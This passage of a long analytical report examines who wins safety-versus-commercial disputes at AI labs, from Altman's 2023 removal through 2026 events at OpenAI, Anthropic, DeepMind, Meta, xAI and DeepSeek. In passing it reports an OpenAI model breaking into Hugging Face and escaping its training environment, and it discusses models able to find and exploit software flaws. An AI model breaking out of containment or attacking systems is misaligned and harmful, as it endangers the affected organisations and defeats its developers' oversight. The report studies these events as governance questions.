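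The attention a resignation gets doesn't show how many people agree with it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, but his posts reached 142 million views within about two days. Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years.

### Commercial staff

Almost none of this evidence covers the people who sell AI. Sun interviewed researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had published papers, and everyone whose resignation made the news worked on research or safety.

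The petition shows a small exception to the three-part picture. Nine of the signers gave titles in sales or go-to-market, six of them at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. They include Anthropic's head of sales to small and medium-sized businesses and an account executive who sells to governments. A few OpenAI staff who install AI for customers also signed, as did some recruiters and a lawyer. So at least some commercial staff are worried enough to say so under their own names.

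Nine is still a very small number at companies where sales was the largest category of job openings that spring. Commercial staff may worry less, but there are other possible explanations. Hundreds of signers gave no job title and others were anonymous, so the real number could be several times higher. The petition may also have spread mainly among researchers, who know one another across companies in a way that salespeople don't. And people whose job is to reassure customers have an extra reason not to sign a public warning about the product.

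The finance team's complaint about the biological-weapons filters doesn't show whether staff share the worry either, since the team's job was to watch costs whatever its members thought about the danger. Anthropic already surveys its employees about how AI affects their work. It could also ask how worried they are and publish the answers by department, but no lab seems to have done so.

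## Who prevails when safety and business conflict

Employees worried about safety change what a lab does only if they sometimes win arguments against people who want to release or sell something. Most of these arguments, such as whether a team gets two more weeks of testing, never become public. Outsiders hear about a dispute when it ends in a resignation, a lawsuit or an announcement, so the known cases are probably more bitter than the usual ones.

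Executives can also present almost any decision as a safety decision, so a delay that costs the company nothing is weak evidence that its leaders are worried about safety. Voluntarily giving up revenue is much better evidence that they are. Dropping a promise once it becomes expensive is similarly good evidence that they aren't.

### The board's attempt to remove Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he got his job back late the following Tuesday. The directors lost even though they had all the formal power they needed. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and they owed their duty to its mission rather than to its investors.

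The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications." Fortune (2023) pointed out a few days later that it had not explained further. Greg Brockman resigned in solidarity. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had announced that both men would lead a new AI research team at the company. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter calling on every director to resign and reinstate Altman. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft if the board refused.

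The staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and the investors had not yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, but it revived as soon as he returned. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and conceivably more. Divided evenly among 770 people, that would be about $1.3 million each, although holdings were uneven and other investors could sell too.

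The share sale was a strong motive for signing, but it can't have been the only one. An employee who cared only about OpenAI's mission might also have signed, because the company could hardly have pursued that mission after losing most of its researchers to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him, yet both signed. Signing therefore didn't necessarily mean having confidence in Altman, let alone wanting OpenAI to sell AI faster.

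Some signers of the open letter may have been bluffing. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), a summary of a Business Insider report, describes staff who didn't want to work for Microsoft because they thought it slow and bureaucratic. This account is second-hand, but it makes sense, since people about to sell shares had more to gain from Altman's return than from a new employer. Still, the directors couldn't safely assume that the signers were bluffing.

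### What witnesses told the court

Several of the people involved testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He prepared a 52-page document for the board. He said Altman undermined executives and set them against one another, and that such conduct didn't help with any grand goal, including safe AGI.

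Murati's complaint was similar. She said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, told the court that the decision had "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

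Quartz (2026) reported that Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" that he had not seen coming. He said he had watched years of his work almost get destroyed. He also told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Sutskever's testimony is the most persuasive because it was against his financial interest. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and Musk was asking the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion and to remove Altman and Brockman. Sutskever runs a competing start-up, Safe Superintelligence, but his stake still gave him good reason to want OpenAI to do well.

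These three witnesses testified mostly about whether Altman told the truth, and none of them seems to have described a particular model that the board thought too dangerous to release. This fits poorly with the idea that November 2023 was a straightforward battle between safety and profit. Karen Hao argues in her book, which Big Think summarizes, that there was an ideological rift and the commercial side won. Her explanation and theirs are closer than they look, because the board existed partly to stop the company if its AI became dangerous, and it couldn't do that if the chief executive misled it. Dario Amodei made much the same complaint in 2020.

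After Altman's dismissal, the remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it. If the merger had gone ahead, Amodei would presumably have taken Altman's job. The talks show how far some directors were willing to go and how little they had prepared, since they were looking for a new leader after they had already fired Altman.

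Sutskever, the most senior researcher at OpenAI, feared superintelligence and had spent a year building a case against Altman, but he changed sides within days. He told the court that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. So he had concluded that losing the staff would be worse than keeping Altman.

The episode best supports the view that the labs have become ordinary technology companies, because a chief executive with the confidence of staff and investors beat a board that had neither. Whatever its cause, it also had lasting effects on safety. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that he had worried about the company's culture before the crisis, and that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety more or less confirmed his worries.

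### The end of Superalignment

The Superalignment team lost both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, in May 2024, ten months after it was formed. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. As he left, Leike complained publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products", a line that Fortune (2024) quoted again that October. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get the chips it needed.

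Leike made his complaint as he left OpenAI, before joining Anthropic gave him a reason to keep criticizing it. The complaint fits OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it had promised his team. The people who allocated the chips could let that promise lapse without saying so, by putting other projects first each time.

Fortune reported that Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and a more gung-ho commercial team. This is some of the best evidence for rival camps because it describes a recurring conflict between groups with different jobs. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months leading up to August 2024, and Murati left soon afterward.

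In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together, with another employer ready to hire them, and the board gave in within days. The safety researchers who resigned in 2024 left a few at a time, and OpenAI could keep building and selling its models without them. They were scarce and talented, but their leverage depended on how much the company needed their work. Each departure also made the next argument harder for the colleagues who stayed.

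### Safety moves into research

Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026 after two years as OpenAI's head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in her new role as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had already made safety report to a research leader once in the previous two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

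There is a reasonable case for putting safety staff inside research. A separate safety team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and can then do little except object. Safety staff inside research can change how the model learns, and may get chips more easily if their manager also controls the large experiments. The drawback is that the same manager has to answer for research progress. If she has to choose between an extra month of safety work and a better model, nobody of equal rank has the job of arguing for the safety work.

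In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had reported that senior people in existing teams were taking over those subjects. The two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement and differ mostly on whether specialists in different teams still count as a Preparedness team.

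Leaders chose both changes. An organization chart doesn't show how often a safety team prevails, so neither change shows that business won. The number of launches Glaese or Jain has delayed would help, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published it.

### Two weeks without training

After its model broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. The company had also decided that Astra, an unreleased model that it says was not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development at that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

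OpenAI's explanations of the pause don't quite match. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems with better isolation, more monitoring and stronger alignment training. Both the break-in and the Critical rating probably mattered. If OpenAI had faced only the rating, it might have argued over what "Critical" meant, but that would have been hard while the break-in was in the news.

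The pause was limited. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error. It restarted the big run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI also accepted a delay in selling Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to the government (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September the company announced limits on the release because Astra could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. It also deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026).

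The two-week pause is the clearest win for safety at OpenAI since 2023. The leaders followed a written rule even though it delayed them while they were trying to overtake Anthropic. But the delay was short, and the alternative was to keep training in an environment from which a model had just escaped. An ordinary company might well have done the same to protect itself from lawsuits. Anthropic was under less pressure and didn't pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause.

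### Three researchers and an outside auditor

OpenAI also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The three safety staff OpenAI fired that autumn were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute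 over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three fired employees handled information, but it didn't disclose the details.

The researchers have given a more specific account, but they are also defending their reputations, and employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. Both sides could be partly right, because someone who works with an outside auditor has to decide every day what to share and might break a confidentiality rule while doing the job conscientiously. In that case the conflict would be over what OpenAI allows employees to share, which its leaders decided.

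The three who were dismissed wrote a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about whether the company could monitor Astra. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. They also said that colleagues had become afraid to speak. If OpenAI keeps giving METR the same access, that will count against their interpretation. Even if the company's account is entirely accurate, colleagues could still be afraid to speak after the dispute ends.

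### The executives who ran the business

OpenAI's commercial leadership changed even more than its safety leadership in 2026. Three of the most senior people on the business side left their jobs in about a month, but this did not mean that business had lost to safety.

Fidji Simo, who ran product and business as OpenAI's number two, stepped down in July because a chronic illness, postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, had worsened severely. After three months of medical leave, she became a part-time adviser, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her departure is therefore not evidence of whether safety or business prevails at OpenAI.

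Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, announced his departure in August. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left the same week after about eight months in the job. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave", but The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman had called to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end. The Information's account is easier to believe, because departing executives usually say that leaving was their own choice.

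Dresser doesn't seem to have lost her job because of poor sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers had risen 32% in July alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). OpenAI hired her replacement, Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity company Wiz to speed up that growth. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes to strategy, as OpenAI prepared to go public and tried to pass Anthropic in sales to businesses.

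Brockman took on more with each departure. He took over product strategy when Simo went on leave, and then almost the entire commercial operation. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, cites a report in The Verge that he now answers only to Altman. This doesn't fit the three-part picture, because the leadership core and the business side had largely become the same people, whatever Brockman privately fears about AI. A founder was running sales, and he replaced a professional manager to make the company sell more.

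### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's leaders have a better record of sincere worry about safety, so their decisions are a better test of what such worry achieves. In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its safety policy in smaller ways before the much larger revision of 2026. For example, it dropped a promise to define the next level of danger before training models that reached the current one, and it narrowed its protections against theft by insiders. Critics complained that it didn't draw attention to these changes. Anthropic defended the 2026 revision openly, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones pressed on, the world could end up less safe. The new policy put more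 weight on regular public reports about risk. Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it both led the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This argument is serious and follows from the founders' original reason for staying at the frontier. The sales staff also did not force the change on reluctant safety staff. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company to work on the policy, had worried about AI for more than a decade.

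But the same argument could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, because everyone knew then that rivals might not stop. The promise was valuable because it committed the company to accept a loss it would later be tempted to avoid. A promise that applies only to the leader in a race is also easy to escape, because several companies can each believe someone else is ahead. Amodei's promise at the stock market listing to take as long as necessary therefore depended more on his word than it would have a year earlier.

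The revision is the best evidence that competition can override leaders' safety concerns even when no one in the company opposes them. OpenAI's policy still required a pause in August, and OpenAI paused. But OpenAI had just suffered a larger break-in than any Anthropic had recently faced, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders are more worried. Still, a rule they had left in place helped produce the caution that people usually expect from a safety-minded culture.

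### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic refused to give way to the Pentagon, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei said publicly that he could not in good conscience agree to drop these exceptions.

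President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a designation normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

The contract was small beside Anthropic's sales to businesses. The supply-chain label was a far bigger threat, because military contractors are large customers and might have had to stop using Claude. Amodei refused without knowing how far the government would go. His refusal is the strongest case for the view that worried leaders set the company's course. It also helped send Claude to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

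Amodei may not have been entirely free to compromise. Curi reported that some of Anthropic's researchers had made a deal harder to reach. Staff who had joined because of the company's principles might also have left if he had publicly abandoned those principles. Leaders made the decision, but the employees they had selected for such beliefs made compromise riskier.

The dispute was only partly about AI safety in the usual sense. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, but its objection to surveillance was about a government using obedient AI. That concern is closer to what frightened Ivan Vendrov in 2023 than to the fear of a model escaping control. Because OpenAI signed its own agreement so quickly, Anthropic's refusal affected what Claude would do more than what the Pentagon could do.

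### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and to organizations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work.

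Anthropic gave up revenue by not releasing Mythos widely, apparently without outside pressure to do so. A wide release would have brought in customers from OpenAI while Mythos was ahead. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for restraint. Large models are expensive to run, some of the partners were already among the industry's biggest customers, and a product too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. But the accusation that this was a publicity stunt is weaker than it was for GPT-2, because Mythos could do what Anthropic described.

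A lab also gives up less by limiting a release than by limiting research. Anthropic could keep using Mythos itself and training its successors, much as Amodei had wanted OpenAI to do with GPT-3. A limited release protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but much less from the danger Amodei writes about most, an AI that its own developer can't control.

OpenAI later held back Astra for similar reasons, and according to Axios, both companies release some models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have felt obliged to match Anthropic's example, as the founders' "race to the top" argument predicts, or the companies may have reached the same decision independently because both had built models that could break into computer systems.

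### The cases compared

| Case | Outcome | Main cause | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | He returned within days and safety-focused directors left | Forced by staff, with investors' help | Ordinary company |
| Superalignment, 2024 | The team never got its chips and OpenAI dissolved it | Chosen by leaders, amid competition for chips | Rival camps |
| Safety under research, July 2026 | Safety teams report to a research executive | Chosen by leaders | Unclear |
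| Pause in training, summer 2026 | Two weeks for some runs, longer for others | Chosen by leaders after a break-in | Worried leadership, weakly |
| Researchers fired, October 2026 | OpenAI upheld the dismissals | Chosen by leaders, for disputed reasons | Unclear |
| Commercial executives, 2026 | Simo left through illness; Brockman gained control of the business | Leaders' choice for Dresser's exit, driven by competition | Ordinary company |
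| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Withdrawn, apart from a narrow exception | Chosen by leaders, driven by competition | Ordinary company, despite worried leaders |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic kept its two exceptions and lost government business | Chosen by leaders, with pressure from researchers | Worried leadership |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Selected organizations only | Chosen by leaders | Worried leadership |

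Leaders made most of these decisions. Staff clearly forced only one, the return of a chief executive whom the safety-minded directors had removed. They also influenced the Pentagon dispute, but how much is harder to measure. Hundreds of employees acted together only when the company's survival and their own shares were at risk, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that worried staff will restrain a lab.

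Competition had the most effect when labs couldn't estimate how much they would lose by being cautious. Leaders could estimate the losses from the OpenAI pause and from keeping Mythos off the open market. A company that promises to stop training until a model is safe could lose its place at the frontier, and Anthropic withdrew that promise. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit this pattern so well, because Anthropic refused even though the possible losses were large and hard to predict, but refusing didn't require it to let a rival build a better model. No lab in these cases stayed stopped while a competitor overtook it.

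## Whether the picture fits Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Anthropic's founders could refuse the Pentagon because they run the company and hold half its votes. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, so they didn't get to decide whether Google signed its own Pentagon deal in April 2026. The three-part picture depends on the people at the top of a lab being able to act on their fears, and other owners may not let them. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, Elon Musk controls xAI, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

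### Google DeepMind's founders and their owner

DeepMind largely fit the picture when it began. Its three founders were a socially close group, and at least one of them was frightened of AI before the company had anything to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, one of the founders, told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He had met his co-founder Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother.

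Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a history of the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how DeepMind's founders tried to make the sale to Google include commitments to keep their technology away from the military and to set up an ethics board. The board met once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, adds that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. The fund might have given the lab its own money if it had worked.

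The founders pursued independence for years, mostly out of public view, which is fairly good evidence that they meant what they said. But many founders who sell a company later want it back, for reasons unrelated to humanity's future. Mallaby's book is also based on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it probably reflects how Hassabis sees his own motives.

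### From research lab to Gemini

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California. Hassabis ran the combined lab. According to TBPN Digest, he used "strike teams", a method from his earlier career in video games, to move researchers from their own projects to shared code with a defined goal. The method helped Gemini overtake OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years.

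Some researchers felt they were no longer doing the job they had joined to do. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab" and that Google was suddenly asking them to build products. By July 2026 DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. Some moved to Gemini and others to subjects such as nuclear fusion. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left the company.

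In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Google's researchers had published the transformer design in 2017. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a researcher said, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind's rules also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, so their purpose seems to have been commercial, unlike that of the secrecy Amodei wanted at OpenAI. The company said it remained committed to publishing.

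DeepMind has both research staff and commercial pressure, but most of the commercial staff work elsewhere in Google. The sharpest division is between researchers who came for open-ended science and those who build Gemini, though both groups might have the same job title.

### Who runs DeepMind now

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity.

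Observers disagreed about whether Hassabis had chosen to step back. Three DeepMind engineers thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one of them said reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for a while. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom. The disagreement hardly affects the three-part picture, because either way the founder best known for worrying about AGI no longer manages the people building it. Accounts of Kavukcuoglu focus on his technical work and his closeness to Pichai, and contain little about what he fears.

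Hassabis may not have set the lab's mood even before August. In Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, one engineer says he never saw Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Google co-founder Sergey Brin was "incredibly hands-on". A former employee calls Hassabis "known but not seen" and contrasts him with Amodei. Google replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office. Only four current and former employees spoke for the article, and they had more reason than usual to blame their leaders after a summer of missed deadlines and 60-hour weeks.

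### Staff against the Pentagon deal

Google's agreement lets the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, the condition that Anthropic refused. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, spent months arguing against the deal internally and tried to recruit Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, as an ally. Turner resigned in June.

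In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, so either he had changed his mind about the danger or he had accepted that Google would decide. The change angered many engineers, and after the Pentagon deal a group of them in London began a union drive, the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier lab. Google has declined to recognize the union voluntarily but is negotiating.

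This nearly reverses the three-part picture. The visible worry came from staff, who were concerned more about weapons and surveillance than extinction, and senior management overruled them. At Anthropic, the chief executive agreed with researchers who had similar objections.

Some of the unhappy staff have gone to Anthropic. The data company Zeki estimates that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures don't show whether people chose Anthropic because they were worried. DeepMind staff also told Nolan that colleagues wanted shares in companies about to go public, and Anthropic would have attracted people with either motive.

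### Meta's researchers and its product chiefs

Meta has had one of the clearest conflicts between research and business, but nobody in it seems to have been arguing for safety.

Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 on three conditions: he would keep his post at New York University, he wouldn't move to California, and the new lab would publish its results. Mark Zuckerberg agreed, and LeCun set up Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR) to do fundamental research. After ChatGPT came out, Zuckerberg created a separate generative AI unit to turn research into products quickly. According to *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, the unit reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, and took many of FAIR's researchers and engineers.

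LeCun gave his side in an interview with the Financial Times (Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). He said that Zuckerberg's pressure for speed had made communication break down. FAIR had new ideas, but the product unit chose what was "essentially safe and proved", by which he meant commercially cautious. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was a flop. LeCun admitted that the team had "fudged" its benchmark results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests, and said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

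In May, Cox divided the work between an AI products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). That arrangement lasted only weeks. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labeling company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, began reporting to Wang.

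He left at the end of the year. He told Heikkilä that staying had become politically difficult, since the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and he considered large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He also wanted to apply his research to things like jet engines, which didn't interest Meta. LeCun has dismissed warnings about extinction for years, and fear played no part in his departure. The most famous dispute between Meta and one of its scientists was therefore about which technology would work and who would decide.

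The conflict between research and products continued after he lost. Wang's core team, TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), has about 100 handpicked researchers. *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) describes their offices next to Zuckerberg's, behind glass, and an "us-versus-them" mentality between them and his longtime executives. Cox and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted to train the next model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising, but Wang wanted to catch up with rival models first. According to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), Wang's researchers hoped to create a "godlike" superintelligence and thought the executives cared only about social media. This conflict closely resembles the quarrels between OpenAI's camps, except that no Safety camp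 is involved.

### What people at Meta are afraid of

Zuckerberg explains Meta's models by how they would help the company. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, he said that superintelligence would help Meta run itself better and build all kinds of things, and that its products needed particular skills, such as understanding images. The worry he and Wang described was financial. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. Wang recalled that the finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside many times at an executive gathering to warn that a bad model would be "really, really, really bad" for the company.

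Many other employees fear for their jobs. In spring 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000, according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). Staff accused the company of spying on them through an internal program for training AI. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes engineers drafted into labeling data and reports that even the chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". These accounts cover a large social media company as well as a lab, and the year may have been much better for the 100 people in TBD Lab.

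A few people at Meta worry about AI itself. The chief scientist and the others who signed the July petition have expressed more worry in public than Zuckerberg, who disagreed with the petition.

At Meta, the personal ties that matter are those to Zuckerberg. He holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can reorganize thousands of employees based on his opinion of one person. In April 2025 he messaged Wang, whom he had admired for years, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position, starting with the point that Meta needed a small number of excellent people. Another recruit, Daniel Gross, had founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, one of the most worried people in the industry. Despite their close ties, Gross left to work on Meta's AI products.

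Wang later grew frustrated with Zuckerberg's constant oversight, according to Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push*, which relies on unnamed sources. The two men were friendly on the podcast ten months later, though they were there to promote a new model.

### xAI and a founder who says he is afraid

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive. In March 2023, while he was setting up xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. If a founder's fear were enough to make a lab cautious, xAI should be among the most careful.

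Former staff describe nearly the opposite. Two of them told The Verge in February 2026 that little remained of xAI's safety work. One called it "a dead org", and another said Musk wanted the chatbot Grok to be more "unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies and that he didn't want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI made a milder version of it when it moved safety staff into research. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report, which made Musk's claim hard to check.

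The pace at xAI was extreme even by the industry's standards. Mike Liberatore, its finance chief for about three months in 2025, wrote on LinkedIn that he had worked in the office seven days a week, for more than 120 hours a week. When the co-founder Igor Babuschkin left that August, he thanked Musk for teaching him a "maniacal sense of urgency". He was starting an investment firm that would back AI safety research, so he evidently cared about safety, but he didn't accuse xAI of neglecting it.

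By mid-February 2026, six of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left. They gave various reasons, including illness and new ventures, and Musk said that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. These exits are weak evidence of a dispute over safety, but they show that xAI has no lasting group of leaders apart from Musk. SpaceX, which he also controls, bought the company that month.

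At xAI, the important ties are personal ones with Musk. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that some executives had clashed with two of his closest advisers over management and finances. Nobody has described in much detail how xAI's sales staff or ordinary engineers think about AI risk, and The Verge's sources had already left the company.

### DeepSeek, a lab with few salespeople

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the lab with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had started with university friends. Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's culture comes from two long interviews he gave to the Chinese business publication Waves, in 2023 and July 2024.

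DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Waves that the company's goal was AGI and that it had no plans to raise money in the short term. His problem was getting advanced chips, which the United States had restricted. He set no performance targets, and anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without approval. One of DeepSeek's best-known technical advances, a way of making models cheaper to run, began as a young researcher's personal interest. Liang hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from China's top universities, and valued curiosity over experience. Former employees gave Reuters a similar account in February 2025, describing a company more like a research institute than a business, with little hierarchy and eight-hour days, which is unusual in Chinese technology.

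On this evidence DeepSeek had only one of the picture's three groups. The hedge fund funded the lab, so it needed few commercial staff, and Liang said he wanted neither to lose money nor to make huge profits. The company may have changed since his interviews, however. It became world famous in January 2025, and that March The Information reported that it had restricted some employees' foreign travel. Employees under such restrictions are unlikely to talk freely to reporters.

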